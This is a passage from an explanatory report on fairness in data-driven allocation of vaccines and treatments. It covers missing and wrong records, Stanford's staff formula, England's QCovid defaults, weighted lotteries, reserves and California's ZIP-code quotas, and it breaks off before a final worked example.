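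The Demographic and Health Surveys Program continues in a smaller form. The Gates Foundation gave $39 million in July 2025 to keep the existing data available and finish some surveys, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. According to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), 15 surveys were under way in May 2026, and the programme had released six new datasets in the previous six months. But the Gates grant ends in June 2028, and the programme has no long-term funding. Technical support for countries and research on survey methods have stopped.

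The poorest countries rely most on the surveys and would lose the most without them. PRB reports that the surveys supplied 57% of the data on under-five deaths in the least developed countries used in the United Nations' 2024 population estimates, compared with 16% worldwide.

Kananura and colleagues describe routine facility data as a promising alternative to surveys as survey funding falls, provided that the quality of the data improves. Routine data are more frequent and more local than a survey held every five years or so. However, they can't be used to independently test an allocation based on the same records.

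### Children who have had no vaccine

The problem is clearest with unvaccinated children, because those most in need of a vaccine are often those with no health record. International agencies call children "zero-dose" if they have not had a first dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. *Measuring Zero-Dose Children* explains that this vaccine was chosen because every country's routine programme includes it and babies can have it from six weeks of age, often at their first contact with the health system.

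*Identification of unvaccinated children, Madagascar* (Muller, Mahafeno and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to find unvaccinated children in southern Madagascar by visiting every home. Between August 2024 and June 2025, 3,975 community health workers listed the children under five in 16 districts. Staff then checked the lists against five years of clinic records. Of 368,227 children, 58% had no documented dose, far more than earlier estimates had suggested. The share ranged from 25% in Fort-Dauphin to 86% in Beloha.

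The district figures show how much the choice of data can matter. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 first doses to divide between Beloha and Fort-Dauphin, and health workers give them to zero-dose children wherever possible:

| Basis for dividing doses | Doses to Beloha and Fort-Dauphin | Zero-dose children reached in each |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a documented dose (past use) | 926 and 9,074 | 6% and 100% |
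| All children listed (demographic parity) | 3,527 and 6,473 | 24% and 81% |
| Zero-dose children (equal opportunity) | 6,533 and 3,467 | 44% and 44% |

Under the first rule, Fort-Dauphin would have 1,118 doses left over while about 14,000 children in Beloha went without. Demographic parity leaves a large gap because need differs so much between the two districts. The third rule is possible only because of the household visits, and it would still require enough staff in Beloha to give the vaccines.

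The 58% figure has errors in both directions. Health workers counted children without documents as zero-dose even if a parent remembered a vaccination, which makes the figure too high. But 19% of the targeted local areas did not complete their lists, and Muller and colleagues think these were probably more remote, with more unvaccinated children.

The results never entered the national DHIS2 system. The national vaccination programme had first approved the documents-only definition, then changed its own to include parents' recollections, which the health workers had not collected. A model trained on DHIS2 data would therefore have no information about these children, although local teams used the lists directly. By March 2026, 42,700 zero-dose children in the 16 districts had received the vaccine, equal to about a fifth of the number on the lists.

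Workers from another health programme can also find children whom clinics miss, but only where families let them in. Polio workers in the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Pakistan, found 315,223 zero-dose children under two between 2022 and 2024, according to *Overcoming barriers to polio eradication in challenging subnational geographies*. They found few in one district where a tribal community boycotted the campaigns for more than a year. A model that relies on these counts could easily underestimate need in that district.

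### Classification and the case for acting now

Even with better data, someone still has to decide which categories qualify for help. Naidoo and Naidoo (2026), in *Algorithmic governance in artificial intelligence-driven health systems*, argue that classification itself steers resources. They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of biopolitics, the ways modern states govern populations through statistics and medicine. In their account, health data make some people visible to the authorities, models sort those people into risk levels, and priority rules use those levels to allocate services. They give the example of a priority rule based on economic productivity, which would favour working-age people in cities over disabled and chronically ill people, even if the data were perfect.

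The conceptual paper behind the Gavi article on southern Africa mostly discusses what biased data may have done to COVID-19 vaccination, but figures from Madagascar support its general point. If a ministry paid for extra outreach only in districts where at least half the children were zero-dose, Benenitra would qualify with 2,379 such children, but Amboasary, with 18,602, would not, because they make up only 47% of its children. Counting parents' recollections of vaccination could move other districts below the threshold even if no more children were vaccinated.

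The opposing view is that health systems cannot wait for good data. Gavi's *How adaptive AI is helping stretched health systems do more with less*, an article republished from the World Economic Forum in December 2026, argues that AI tools could offer important support after the steepest fall in aid on record. In one of its examples, Indian organisations sent weekly voice messages to pregnant women, many of whom soon stopped listening. An AI system learned from the women's responses who would benefit most from a call from a person, and a seven-week study of 23,000 women linked the system to a 31% reduction in drop-outs. The article's authors work for a company that builds such tools. The system could also help only women who were already enrolled and had a phone.

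The strongest argument for acting now is that manual allocation relies on the same poor records. *Vaccination strategies to identify and reach zero-dose and under-immunized children* reports, for instance, that planners in the crisis-affected states of Sudan already start from routine coverage estimates. Planning without a model would not improve those estimates. The most direct evidence on whether a model improves on manual planning comes from Sierra Leone's national system, which also works from imperfect facility reports.

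In remote, inaccessible and nomadic communities, the Sudanese planners supplement their estimates by asking tribal leaders and volunteers to help find unvaccinated children. They often use home visits there because full surveys can be too expensive. Planners could use a model for the first estimate without losing what local people know, as long as it didn't replace this work.

Better information can sometimes be collected quickly and cheaply. The household visits in Madagascar took five days in each local area, and the whole exercise cost about €1 per child listed, excluding the digital tools. A ministry could use a model where facilities report reliably and spend its survey money first on the districts that report least.

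## Scores that rank individual patients

Health services with detailed records can rank individuals instead of dividing doses between districts. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in 2020 and 2021, a Californian hospital used a short formula to do this, and England used a statistical model built from millions of records. Both had to decide how to score a blank entry, and they made nearly opposite choices.

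### Stanford's staff vaccine formula

Stanford Medicine had 5,000 doses for its first wave of staff vaccinations in December 2020. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020), Stanford Medicine gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48 and put those with the highest scores first. Employees earned points for being 65 or older, or 25 or younger. According to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020), three other measures depended on a person's job: how common COVID-19 was in that job and department, what share of tests there were positive, and how many of the hospital's tests came from people in that job. The formula also drew on California's public health guidelines.

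Almost none of the hospital's residents and fellows, who are doctors still in training, made the first list. The best figure is seven out of about 1,300, or about one in 190. It comes from the chief residents' open letter, which The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020) reported on the day of the protests. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) gives the same two numbers but applies them to residents alone. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) includes a figure of five, but only in a remark by Andrew Beam of Harvard, who was imagining what a trial run would have revealed.

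Trainees rotate between units, so they had no fixed work location on file. According to an email to residents reported in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020), a missing location earned zero points. In effect, the formula treated unknown exposure to the virus as no exposure. A resident told the Los Angeles Times that some senior doctors on the list had worked from home since the pandemic began (*Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say*, 2020).

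Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, gave a different explanation. She wrote that the formula placed most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders had not realised how few would be in the first 5,000, given the effect of age. Stanford declined to confirm the details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from the blank field.

A simplified version of the formula, with invented weights, shows why filling in the blank might not have been enough. Suppose employees get 1 point for being 65 or older and up to 1 point for exposure in their department, and intensive care earns 0.8. A doctor of 68 belongs to intensive care but works from home, while a resident of 29 treats patients there every day. Each row of the table keeps the corrections above it:

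| Correction | Doctor at home | Resident |
|---|---|---|
| None (blank location counts as zero) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Fill in the resident's location | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Measure actual contact with patients | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Double the weight on exposure | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The resident moves ahead only after the last correction, which changes the formula rather than the data. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the care-management model, also thought the weights were part of the problem. He told the San Francisco Chronicle that the formula seemed to put too much weight on who would become seriously ill and too little on who would be infected (republished by Government Technology as *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*).

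A hospital that wants to prevent deaths can reasonably give priority to older staff. But a person's risk of dying from an infection is the chance of catching it multiplied by the chance of dying once infected. A formula that adds points for the two instead of multiplying them can give a high score to someone with hardly any exposure.

Stanford abandoned the formula within days and asked department heads to name the staff at highest risk. Its new method used three levels of exposure, with emergency, intensive-care and COVID-19 units at the top. By the following Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a dose. The chief residents said leaders had known of the error three days before vaccination began. The chief medical officer said only that the lists were drafts for review that someone had published as final. In *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021),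 Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, told Marketplace that no residents had helped design the formula and that staff had no way to give feedback on it.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) avoided most of these problems with a simpler rule. It put everyone, including cleaners, who worked in COVID-19 units and emergency rooms in one priority group and offered the first appointments by lottery. UCSF still had to know where people worked, but it didn't have to weigh a surgeon's age against a cleaner's exposure. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated were nurses and medical residents.

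### How researchers built and tested QCovid

England's Chief Medical Officer commissioned a far more elaborate score, QCovid, from researchers led by the University of Oxford. In *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*, Clift, Coupland and colleagues (2020) used records from 1,205 general practices. They developed the model on three-quarters of the practices, with 6.08 million adults, and tested it on the rest, with 2.17 million. The main outcome was death from COVID-19 in the 97 days from 24 January 2020, with 4,384 deaths in the development data and 1,722 in the test data.

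According to the *Common protocol for validation of the QCOVID algorithm*, the model uses 40 pieces of information, including age, sex, ethnicity, housing, body mass index, neighbourhood deprivation, and 33 items on illnesses and treatments. The data on deaths came from national registers and test results, so the outcome the model predicts did not depend on how well a general practice had recorded a patient's illnesses.

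The 5% of people with the highest predicted risk accounted for 76% of the deaths in the test data, and the top 20% accounted for 94%. Age alone would also have found many of these people. In the development data, people aged 80 and over made up about 6% of adults, and people aged 70 and over about 16%. Comparing those groups with equally large groups chosen by QCovid in the test data gives a rough estimate of what the model added:

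| Share of adults covered | Deaths among those covered, oldest first | Deaths among those covered, highest QCovid score first |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 62% | 79% |
| 16% | 82% | 92% |

The score's advantage over ranking by age shrinks as supply grows. It was also smaller in practice than in these figures, because England was already giving care home residents priority. They made up 0.6% of the adults in the development data but 24% of the deaths.

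Clift and colleagues tested the model separately in nine ethnic groups and found that it performed about as well in each as it did overall. This is good evidence that the score could rank people within a group, although some groups were small, with only 18 deaths among Chinese patients in the development data. The researchers also had to impute the ethnicity of some patients in the test data.

A score can rank people well within each group and still overstate or understate one group's risk relative to another's. Detecting this requires checking calibration separately for each group, but the paper's calibration plots combine all of them. The score placed about 13% of Caribbean patients in the top 5% for risk, compared with 5% of white patients and 2% of Chinese patients.

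These differences partly reflect where the virus had spread, because QCovid predicts the chance of both catching COVID-19 and dying of it. A group that stayed at home in the spring of 2020 could look safer than it would be once infected. Clift and colleagues warn that the absolute risks would change with infection rates and social distancing. In May and June 2020, predicted death rates for high-risk people were already poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted the model to the new period.

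### Blank entries for weight and ethnicity

In the development data, 19% of patients had no recorded ethnicity and 15% had no BMI. Clift and colleagues filled these gaps by multiple imputation, on the assumption that the values were missing at random. NHS Digital, the agency that ran the model on national records in February 2021, used fixed values instead, which it lists in *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment*:

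| Missing item | During development | In the national ranking |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | Imputed | 31 |
| Ethnicity | Imputed | The group with the highest risk |
| Sex | No gaps | The sex with the highest risk |
| Neighbourhood deprivation | Imputed | UK average |
| Diagnosis of an illness | Treated as absent | No default, so treated as absent |

According to *Additional people are now being added to the Shielded Patient List*, an article in Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs), NHS Digital used high-risk defaults when data were missing: Black African for ethnicity and male for sex. It chose them so that people with incomplete records would not miss out, and accepted that this would overestimate the risk for some.

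It called a BMI of 31 the midpoint of the available data. That number is halfway between 15 and 47, the limits it set for plausible values, but about three-quarters of the patients with a recorded BMI in the development data were below 30.

People with blank fields were less likely to die of COVID-19. In the development data, 38 in every 100,000 people without a recorded BMI died of it, compared with 78 in every 100,000 people with one. For ethnicity, the figures were 60 and 75. These averages suggest that a blank field was not usually a sign of high risk. They do not show how inaccurate the defaults were for any one person, because many people with blank fields were probably young and rarely saw a doctor, and QCovid already takes age into account.

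According to Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data*, NHS Digital used at least one default in place of missing data for about 430,000 patients. NHS Digital thought a single default was highly unlikely to push anyone over the threshold. Generous defaults are easier to defend for advice than for scarce doses, because an unnecessary letter advising someone to stay at home does limited harm to other people, while an earlier vaccine appointment for one person means a later one for somebody else.

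The defaults also did not help patients with undiagnosed illnesses. NHS Digital did not calculate a score for people whose recorded risk factors could not raise their score to the threshold, which could exclude a patient with several undiagnosed conditions.

### Who moved up the queue in England

The government announced on 16 February 2021 that about 1.7 million more people would join the Shielded Patient List, which identified those at highest risk. ITV News' *New shielding criteria* (2021) reported that 820,000 of them had not yet been vaccinated and would move up the queue. NHS England's letter to doctors, *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021), put those under 65 at the top of the sixth priority group.

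The number added was lower, at 1.5 million according to the Office for National Statistics. NHS Digital's figures for 22 February, which Pulse analysed, break this down into 275,000 people under 40, 577,000 aged 40 to 69 and 683,000 aged 70 or over. The oldest group was already eligible because of age, which leaves about 852,000 people under 70, close to the 820,000 in the announcement.

COVID-19 mostly killed old people, so the large number of young adults is surprising, and missing data cannot explain most of it. NHS Digital's two thresholds were a 0.5% absolute risk of catching and dying of COVID-19 and a relative risk of 10, meaning ten times the risk of someone of the same age and sex without other risk factors. Hardly anyone under 40 could have reached the first. In the test data, fewer than 30 of about 842,000 people under 40 were in the top 5% for absolute risk, and the cutoff for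 that group was only 0.24%. Nearly all of the 275,000 must therefore have qualified through their relative risk.

Ranking by relative risk can order people differently from ranking by the chance of death. Two examples in Clift and colleagues' paper imply a risk of death of about 0.010% for a white man of 55 with no risk factors, and about 0.0004% for a white woman of 30 with none. A woman of 30 with ten times that baseline would have a risk of 0.004%. She would move to the top of the sixth group, while the man, with two and a half times her risk, would wait for his age group.

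An authority could defend ranking patients by relative risk if it wanted to save the most years of life, or to protect people whose illness makes them unusually vulnerable for their age. But this ranking is a poor way to prevent the most deaths. In the test data, the top 5% by relative risk accounted for 51% of deaths, compared with 76% for the top 5% by absolute risk. Part of the difficulty is that one list served two purposes. A woman of 30 may want to know that her risk is ten times the usual level, even if that is not a good reason to vaccinate her before a man of 55.

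Some young women were on the list because of coding errors. The model sometimes counted gestational diabetes, which develops in pregnancy and often goes away after the birth, as permanent diabetes. NHS Digital let GPs remove these women from the list if they had no other significant condition, a normal recent blood test and a BMI between 16 and 41. The women removed kept their earlier vaccine appointments.

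GPs could also add patients, and could see in the record whether the score had relied on a default. This was a better way to correct errors than Stanford had at first, but it took a lot of work. A GP in Dudley told Pulse that her practice had spent many hours rechecking records and still hadn't resolved every case.

### Impossible heights and weights

A wrong entry can do more damage than a blank one because nothing marks it as doubtful. Liam Thorp, a healthy 32-year-old journalist from Liverpool, received a vaccine invitation the same week as the QCovid announcement. In *Man offered vaccine after NHS error lists him as 6.2cm tall*, Hancock (2021) explains that Thorp was six foot two, but his surgery had recorded his height as 6.2 centimetres when he registered. Combined with his weight of about 17.5 stone, that height gave him a BMI of 28,000, which put him in the sixth priority group. Thorp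 thought the invitation was odd and rang the surgery, which found the error the next day.

When NHS Digital ran QCovid, it partly guarded against such entries by counting any BMI above 47 as 47, because 99.9% of people in the UK have a BMI between 15 and 47. That would still have classed Thorp as severely obese. Treating his entry as missing would have worked better, because the default of 31 is close to his real BMI of about 31.5.

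The same kind of error had a tragic outcome for Alexander Reid. *Clerical error, clinical risk, and the automation of primary care* (Jukaku and Lamba, 2025) reports that in 2004, when Reid was 11, a clinician entered both his height in centimetres and his weight in kilograms as 145. The resulting BMI of 69 stayed on his record for 17 years and led to an early invitation for the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021. In April, the government's vaccine advisers recommended against this vaccine for healthy adults under 30 because of a rare clotting disorder, but advised people who had already had one dose to have the second. Reid had his second dose in May and died six weeks later, aged 28.

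In *Alexander Reid Prevention of future deaths report*, the coroner, Longstaff (2024), linked Reid's death to the vaccine and called for GP software that challenges grossly abnormal values. The British Medical Association (2024) accepted in its reply that the error had led to Reid's early invitation. It added that doctors might have known more about the side effects by the time Reid's age group was due. Higher priority is usually a benefit, but it can also mean getting a new product before its rare harms are known.

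Errors in a relative's record can also affect who is offered a vaccine. According to BBC News' *Errors meant Covid jab given to clot victim*, surgeries in Suffolk offered doses about to expire to people who lived with vulnerable patients. They invited Jack Last, who later died, because one parent's record wrongly listed a lung disease and an old telephone number suggested he still lived at home.

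All three men came to public attention because an error had moved them up. Errors that move people down are much harder to notice, because nobody gets a letter to question. Jukaku and Lamba found signs of both kinds of error when they ran a London programme for patients with a BMI above 35. Several patients selected from the records turned out to have a normal weight, and others had probably missed an invitation because their recorded BMI was falsely normal. A limit that catches implausible values, such as a BMI of 28,000, would miss a BMI of 42 recorded as 24.

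### Weighted lotteries

Under any strict ranking, a person just above the cut-off gets a dose and a person just below it gets nothing, even if the difference between them comes from a default value or a typing error. A lottery avoids this by giving everyone a chance. UCSF's lottery gave everyone in the priority group the same odds, but a weighted lottery gives some people better odds without guaranteeing them a dose.

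Each person receives a weight, and the chance of being chosen is proportional to it. If *w* is a person's weight, *S* the number of doses and *W* the sum of everyone's weights, then

chance = *S* × *w*/*W*

as long as no result is above 100%. A hospital whose patients arrive over several weeks can estimate *W* in advance. For each new patient, a computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the patient is eligible for treatment if the number is below their chance. Staff can give an answer at once, and the supply lasts as planned on average.

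Suppose 1,000 patients are eligible for 400 courses of an antiviral, and 300 of them live in disadvantaged areas. The hospital wants to favour those 300, but 100 of them have no usable address on file and so count with everyone else. With a weight of 1.25 for each of the 200 whom it can identify, *W* is 200 × 1.25 + 800 = 1,050. The chances under three rules are:

| Rule | Disadvantaged, address known | Disadvantaged, address missing | Everyone else |
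|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lottery | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Weighted lottery | 48% | 38% | 38% |
| Disadvantaged patients first | 100% | 25% | 25% |

A missing address lowers a disadvantaged patient's chance of treatment by about 10 percentage points under the weighted lottery and 75 points under the strict priority rule. The lottery also leaves the 700 other patients a reasonable chance, but it helps disadvantaged patients less than the priority rule does. A hospital that thinks people from poor areas have a much stronger claim would need a larger weight, and a missing address would then lower a disadvantaged patient's chance by more.

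The main objection to a lottery is that it gives doses to people who need them less. In the earlier example with 280 doses, giving one to everyone with a recorded diagnosis reaches 280 people in need. A weighted lottery that gives those people five times the chance of everyone else reaches only about 136. The lottery narrows the gap in true positive rates from 40 percentage points to 14, but only because the rate falls more in group A (from 90% to 41%) than in group B (from 50% to 27%).

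A lottery is therefore a bad substitute for a score that clearly separates high risk from low. It makes more sense among people whose scores are nearly the same, or whose scores differ because of doubtful data. England, for instance, could have used a lottery within the sixth priority group instead of putting everyone just over a QCovid threshold ahead of everyone just under it.

### Telling record faults from design faults

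One way to tell whether a person's place came from their record or from the score's design is to correct the record, leave the score unchanged and see whether the place changes. By this test, Thorp and Reid were invited early because of their records, as were women whom QCovid flagged only for gestational diabetes. Most of the 275,000 young adults got early places because of the design, since perfect records would not have changed the relative-risk threshold.

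Stanford's failure probably came from both incomplete records and the formula's design, but mostly from the design. The records lacked trainees' work locations, though a hospital that knew its trainees rotated could have asked departments where they were working. Even with complete locations, the formula would still have favored older staff and measured exposure by department. Leonard's account supports this view, since she attributed the result to age.

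A score's design also determines how much harm a bad record can do. Stanford counted a blank as zero, which left out doctors who were treating COVID-19 patients. England counted blanks as high risk, so it called some people too early. Neither choice is right for every vaccine or medicine, but England's was safer for people with gaps in their records, and it made everyone else in the queue wait only slightly longer.

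England also gave GPs a list of patients whom the model had scored below the threshold, so that GPs could review those who came close. Few other safeguards in these cases could find people whose scores an error had lowered. The list did not cover patients whom NHS Digital had never scored, who may have included some of those with the thinnest records.

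## Formulas that divide doses between places

Before a hospital or clinic can rank its patients, an authority has to decide how many doses to send there. Most authorities use some version of one formula, which has the same form as the weighted lottery between patients:

doses = *S* × *w*/*W*

Here *S* is the total supply, *w* is the weight of one place and *W* is the sum of all the weights. The weight may be the place's population, its recorded cases or an estimate of its risk. Weighting by population gives every place the same number of doses per person, which is demographic parity applied to places.

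An error in a formula's weights directly changes how many doses each place gets. Suppose two districts each have 100,000 residents, but the census misses 8% of them in one. If 10,000 doses are divided by counted population, the fully counted district gets 5,208 and the other gets 4,792. Census errors also vary between groups. VentureBeat reported in December 2020 that the US census undercounts Black men aged 30 to 49 by much more than it does Black people or men in general. Errors in population counts are usually small compared with those in case counts.

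### When one district tests half as much

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100,000 residents, of whom 10% are infected. North tests 10,000 people at random and South tests 5,000, so North records 1,000 cases and South records 500. A ministry that divides 9,000 doses by recorded cases will send 6,000 to North and 3,000 to South.

Dividing each district's cases by its tests would solve the problem here, because 10% of tests are positive in both. But clinics rarely test at random. When tests are scarce, staff tend to keep them for people with symptoms, so a larger share comes back positive. If 20% are positive in North and 30% in South, the districts record 2,000 and 1,500 cases. The possible splits are then:

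| Weight | Doses to North | Doses to South |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases, random testing | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Recorded cases, symptoms first | 5,143 | 3,857 |
| Share of tests positive, symptoms first | 3,600 | 5,400 |
| Actual infections | 4,500 | 4,500 |

Case counts favour districts that test more, while the share of positive tests has the opposite bias. A ministry that has both figures can treat them as the ends of a plausible range.

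The bias can also change from month to month. Kwan, Vargo and colleagues (2025), in *The integration of health equity into policy to reduce disparities*, compared richer and poorer neighbourhoods in California during the pandemic. Gaps in testing disappeared during the summer and winter surges of 2020 but came back between them. A correction that suited the surges would have been wrong for the period in between. Hospital admissions and deaths depend less on testing, but they lag behind infections and miss people who never reach a hospital.

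### Tiberius and the shares of American states

The United States allocated COVID-19 vaccines to states by adult population. Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, calculated each state's share with Tiberius, a software platform from the data company Palantir. The Department of War's *Pro Rata Vaccine Distribution is Fair, Equitable*, an official account from the time, describes the calculation. Each week, staff entered the manufacturers' expected output, held back about 5% as a safety stock and divided the rest among the states in proportion to their number of adults. If manufacturers expected to deliver 10 million doses, a state with 3% of the country's adults would get about 285,000.

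Even this formula required officials to decide whom to count where. They took state populations from a 2018 release of the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and territory populations from the Central Intelligence Agency's World Factbook. Military families and veterans overlapped with state populations, so officials used an approximate figure for the Defense Department. The Indian Health Service asked 706 health facilities whether they wanted vaccine from the Service or from their state. Where facilities chose the state, officials added to the state's share.

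The health secretary, Alex Azar, defended dividing doses by population as simple and consistent. "We thought that would be the fairest approach," he said, according to the Associated Press article *Vaccine rollout could ease crisis but who gets it first*. Harald Schmidt, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, replied that the rule did nothing to reduce inequity.

Schmidt, Pathak and colleagues (2020) detail the objection in *Rationing safe and effective Covid-19 vaccines*, using the Social Vulnerability Index, which ranks American areas by social and economic disadvantage. People in the most deprived quarter of the country's population made up 36% of residents in New Mexico but only 12% in New Hampshire. The share was above 25% in 16 states.

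Dividing doses among states by population gives a poor person in New Mexico a worse chance than one in New Hampshire if states serve their poorest residents first, as national advisers had urged. With doses for 12% of its population, New Hampshire could vaccinate everyone in its deprived group, while New Mexico could vaccinate only a third of its deprived group. If each state instead drew lots among all its residents, everyone would have the same odds.

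The National Academies, which advise the US government, had recommended a 10% reserve for the most deprived quarter. A reserve is a fixed share of doses that an authority sets aside for disadvantaged people or areas. Schmidt and colleagues compared reserves within each state with a single national one. A simplified version of their comparison, with doses for 20% of the population and a lottery for all unreserved doses, gives these chances of vaccination for people in the country's most deprived quarter:

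| Rule | New Hampshire | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 20% | 20% |
| Each state reserves 10% for its own poorest quarter | 26% | 24% |
| 10% national reserve | 26% | 26% |

The state reserves fall short in New Mexico because more than a quarter of its people belong to the deprived group, so some of them get no help from the reserve. A national reserve corrects this by sending New Mexico about 4% more doses than its population share and New Hampshire about 5% fewer. At this size, having a reserve matters more than making it national.

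The federal government kept dividing doses by population and left further decisions to the states. *Equitable allocation of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States* (Schmidt, Weintraub and Shen, 2021) reports that 37 of 64 states, cities and territories had adopted some measure of disadvantage by 31 March 2021. The choice of index and the way it was used varied. *Vaccination as an Equaliser* describes states that reserved a percentage of doses for areas with high scores and others that gave those areas a larger weight. It also reports that vaccination rates remained lower in non-White communities.

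### The order of filling a reserve

Two authorities that reserve the same number of doses for disadvantaged people can serve different people, depending on whether they hand out the reserved or the unreserved doses first. *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021) distinguishes two methods. Under a minimum guarantee, the authority hands out the reserved doses first, then gives the rest to whoever ranks highest among the people left. Under an over-and-above reserve, it hands out the unreserved doses first, then gives the reserved ones to disadvantaged people who have not yet received a dose.

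Suppose a city has 100 doses, reserves 20 for people from disadvantaged areas and ranks everyone by medical risk. The number of doses that go to people from those areas depends on how many of them are near the top of the ranking:

| Disadvantaged share among high-ranked people | No reserve | Minimum guarantee | Over-and-above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 30 | 44 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 28 |

In the first row, the minimum guarantee changes nothing because the 20 highest-ranked people from disadvantaged areas, who take the reserved doses, would have received doses anyway. Over-and-above gives the group 24 of the 80 unreserved doses and then all 20 reserved ones. A politician could announce a 20% reserve in either case, and the public could not tell from the percentage whether the reserve had any effect.

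The second row is closer to what happens when sparse records give a group scores that are too low. A minimum guarantee then limits the harm, but it does not help the authority find the sickest people within the group, because the authority still fills the reserve using the same scores.

*Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) simulated an over-and-above reserve for Americans in deprived areas, starting after the highest-priority tier had received its doses. A 20% reserve raised the group's share of each new batch from 30% to 44%, and everyone in the group had a dose after 230 million had been used nationwide. With a 40% reserve, this took 175 million doses. Massachusetts adopted an over-and-above reserve in November 2020 for monoclonal antibodies, a scarce COVID-19 treatment, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024).

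### California and its ZIP codes

California divided its whole supply into quotas, which avoided the question of order. From March 2021 it sent 40% of doses to the most disadvantaged quarter of the state and 20% to each of the other quarters, so the first group got twice as many doses per person. The state's health secretary, Mark Ghaly, justified the 40% share by saying these communities had suffered 40% of hospitalisations and deaths. In *California Leads with Public Health and Vaccine Equity* (2021), the Governor's Office also promised reserved appointments and money for clinics that serve poor patients.

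California ranked areas using the Healthy Places Index, which combines 25 local characteristics such as income, housing and transport. Its developers weighted these characteristics so that the index would match life expectancy as closely as possible. The index leaves out race, which suited California because a state law, Proposition 209, bars using race in such policies.

The developers built the index for census tracts, which are small areas designed for comparing social conditions. To allocate vaccines, the state applied it to ZIP codes, which are postal areas and often much larger. If a ZIP code has 10,000 people in a tract at the 10th percentile of the index and 20,000 in tracts at the 60th, its average is about the 43rd percentile. The ZIP code then falls outside the bottom quarter, and the poor tract gets no extra doses.

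The American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California found 469 tracts in the least healthy quarter that lay outside the priority ZIP codes. More than 2 million people lived in these tracts at the 2010 census, roughly a fifth of everyone the policy should have covered. Latino people made up 53% of these residents, compared with 38% of the state's population. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 104*, although according to its entry, it is unclear whether the formula involved AI.

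State officials had said before the ACLU's analysis that they chose ZIP codes because tracking deliveries that way was operationally simpler, according to the article that the ACLU of Southern California published. This is a fair point, since doses go to clinics and pharmacies that serve people from many tracts. But the state could have delivered by ZIP code and still calculated the weights from tracts. In the example, counting the 10,000 poor residents twice would raise the ZIP code's weight from 30,000 to 40,000. The ZIP code would then get a third more doses, though the formula would not stop the richer residents from taking them.

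CapRadio's *20 lawmakers sign letter claiming states vaccine plan ignores vulnerable communities* (2021) reported that twenty lawmakers from the San Francisco Bay Area raised the same problem in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. They wrote that the Bay Area had 20% of the state's people but that only 2% would see more doses. Newsom replied that the administration stood by the plan "because it's the right thing to do". He and Ghaly both expected rising supply to ease the dispute. Their replies defended helping poor areas, which the lawmakers also supported, but did not address the choice of ZIP codes. San José Spotlight's *State's COVID-19 vaccine plan hurts Santa Clara County's neediest* reported that Santa Clara County officials said the state's formula had made their low-income communities invisible.

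San Diego County's *COVID-19 Health Equity Zip Codes Summary and Vaccinations Report* used a wider list than the state's. It included 34 ZIP codes where at least a quarter of the area lay in one of the county's most disadvantaged tracts, and five more with high case rates. Only 12 of the 39 were on the state's priority list. The wider list catches more mixed areas, but it covers 32% of the county's residents, so any extra help is spread more thinly. The area threshold is also based on land instead of people, and case rates depend on how much testing is done.

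Some ZIP codes had no index score because they had fewer than 1,500 residents or because most residents lived in group settings such as prisons and dormitories. The California Department of Public Health's *COVID-19 Vaccine Progress Dashboard Data by ZIP Code* explains that the state itself assigned each of these ZIP codes to a quartile. It also warns that recorded coverage can exceed 100% in some places and excludes doses from federal agencies such as the Veterans Health Administration.

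The best evaluation of the policy found that vaccination in the priority ZIP codes rose by 28.4% after the change, according to TechTarget. The researchers estimated that the policy prevented 160,892 cases, 10,248 hospitalisations and 679 deaths there over eight months. These estimates do not include any harm from lower supply elsewhere. The state also promised to relax its reopening rules once clinics had given 2 million doses in the priority ZIP codes, so extra supply may not explain the entire rise.

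Gaps in coverage remained. In October 2021, about 80% of Californians aged 12 and over had received at least one dose, but PPIC's *Improving COVID Vaccine Equity in California* (2021) reported lower rates among people with Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes, and in mostly Latino neighbourhoods.

### When better-off residents get there first

A place can receive its fair share of doses and still leave its poorer residents without them. Booking an appointment may require internet access, a car and time off work. Andrews, Ohannessian and Berger-Wolf (2024), in *Modeling Access Differences to Reduce Disparity in Resource Allocation*, built this into an allocation formula. In their model, disadvantaged people obtain doses at a fraction *η* of the speed of others. If they make up a share *β* of a place's residents, they take this share of its doses, as long as everyone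 is still looking for one:

*ηβ*/(*ηβ* + 1 − *β*)

If half the residents are disadvantaged and get doses at half the speed of the others, they receive a third of the doses until all the better-off residents have been served. The remaining doses then go to the disadvantaged residents.

The paper works through a case with three equally large places, where 20%, 50% and 80% of people are disadvantaged and supply covers 70% of the total population. It looks for the split that does most for disadvantaged people overall without straying too far from population shares. With 1,000 people in each place and *η* at one half, the results are:

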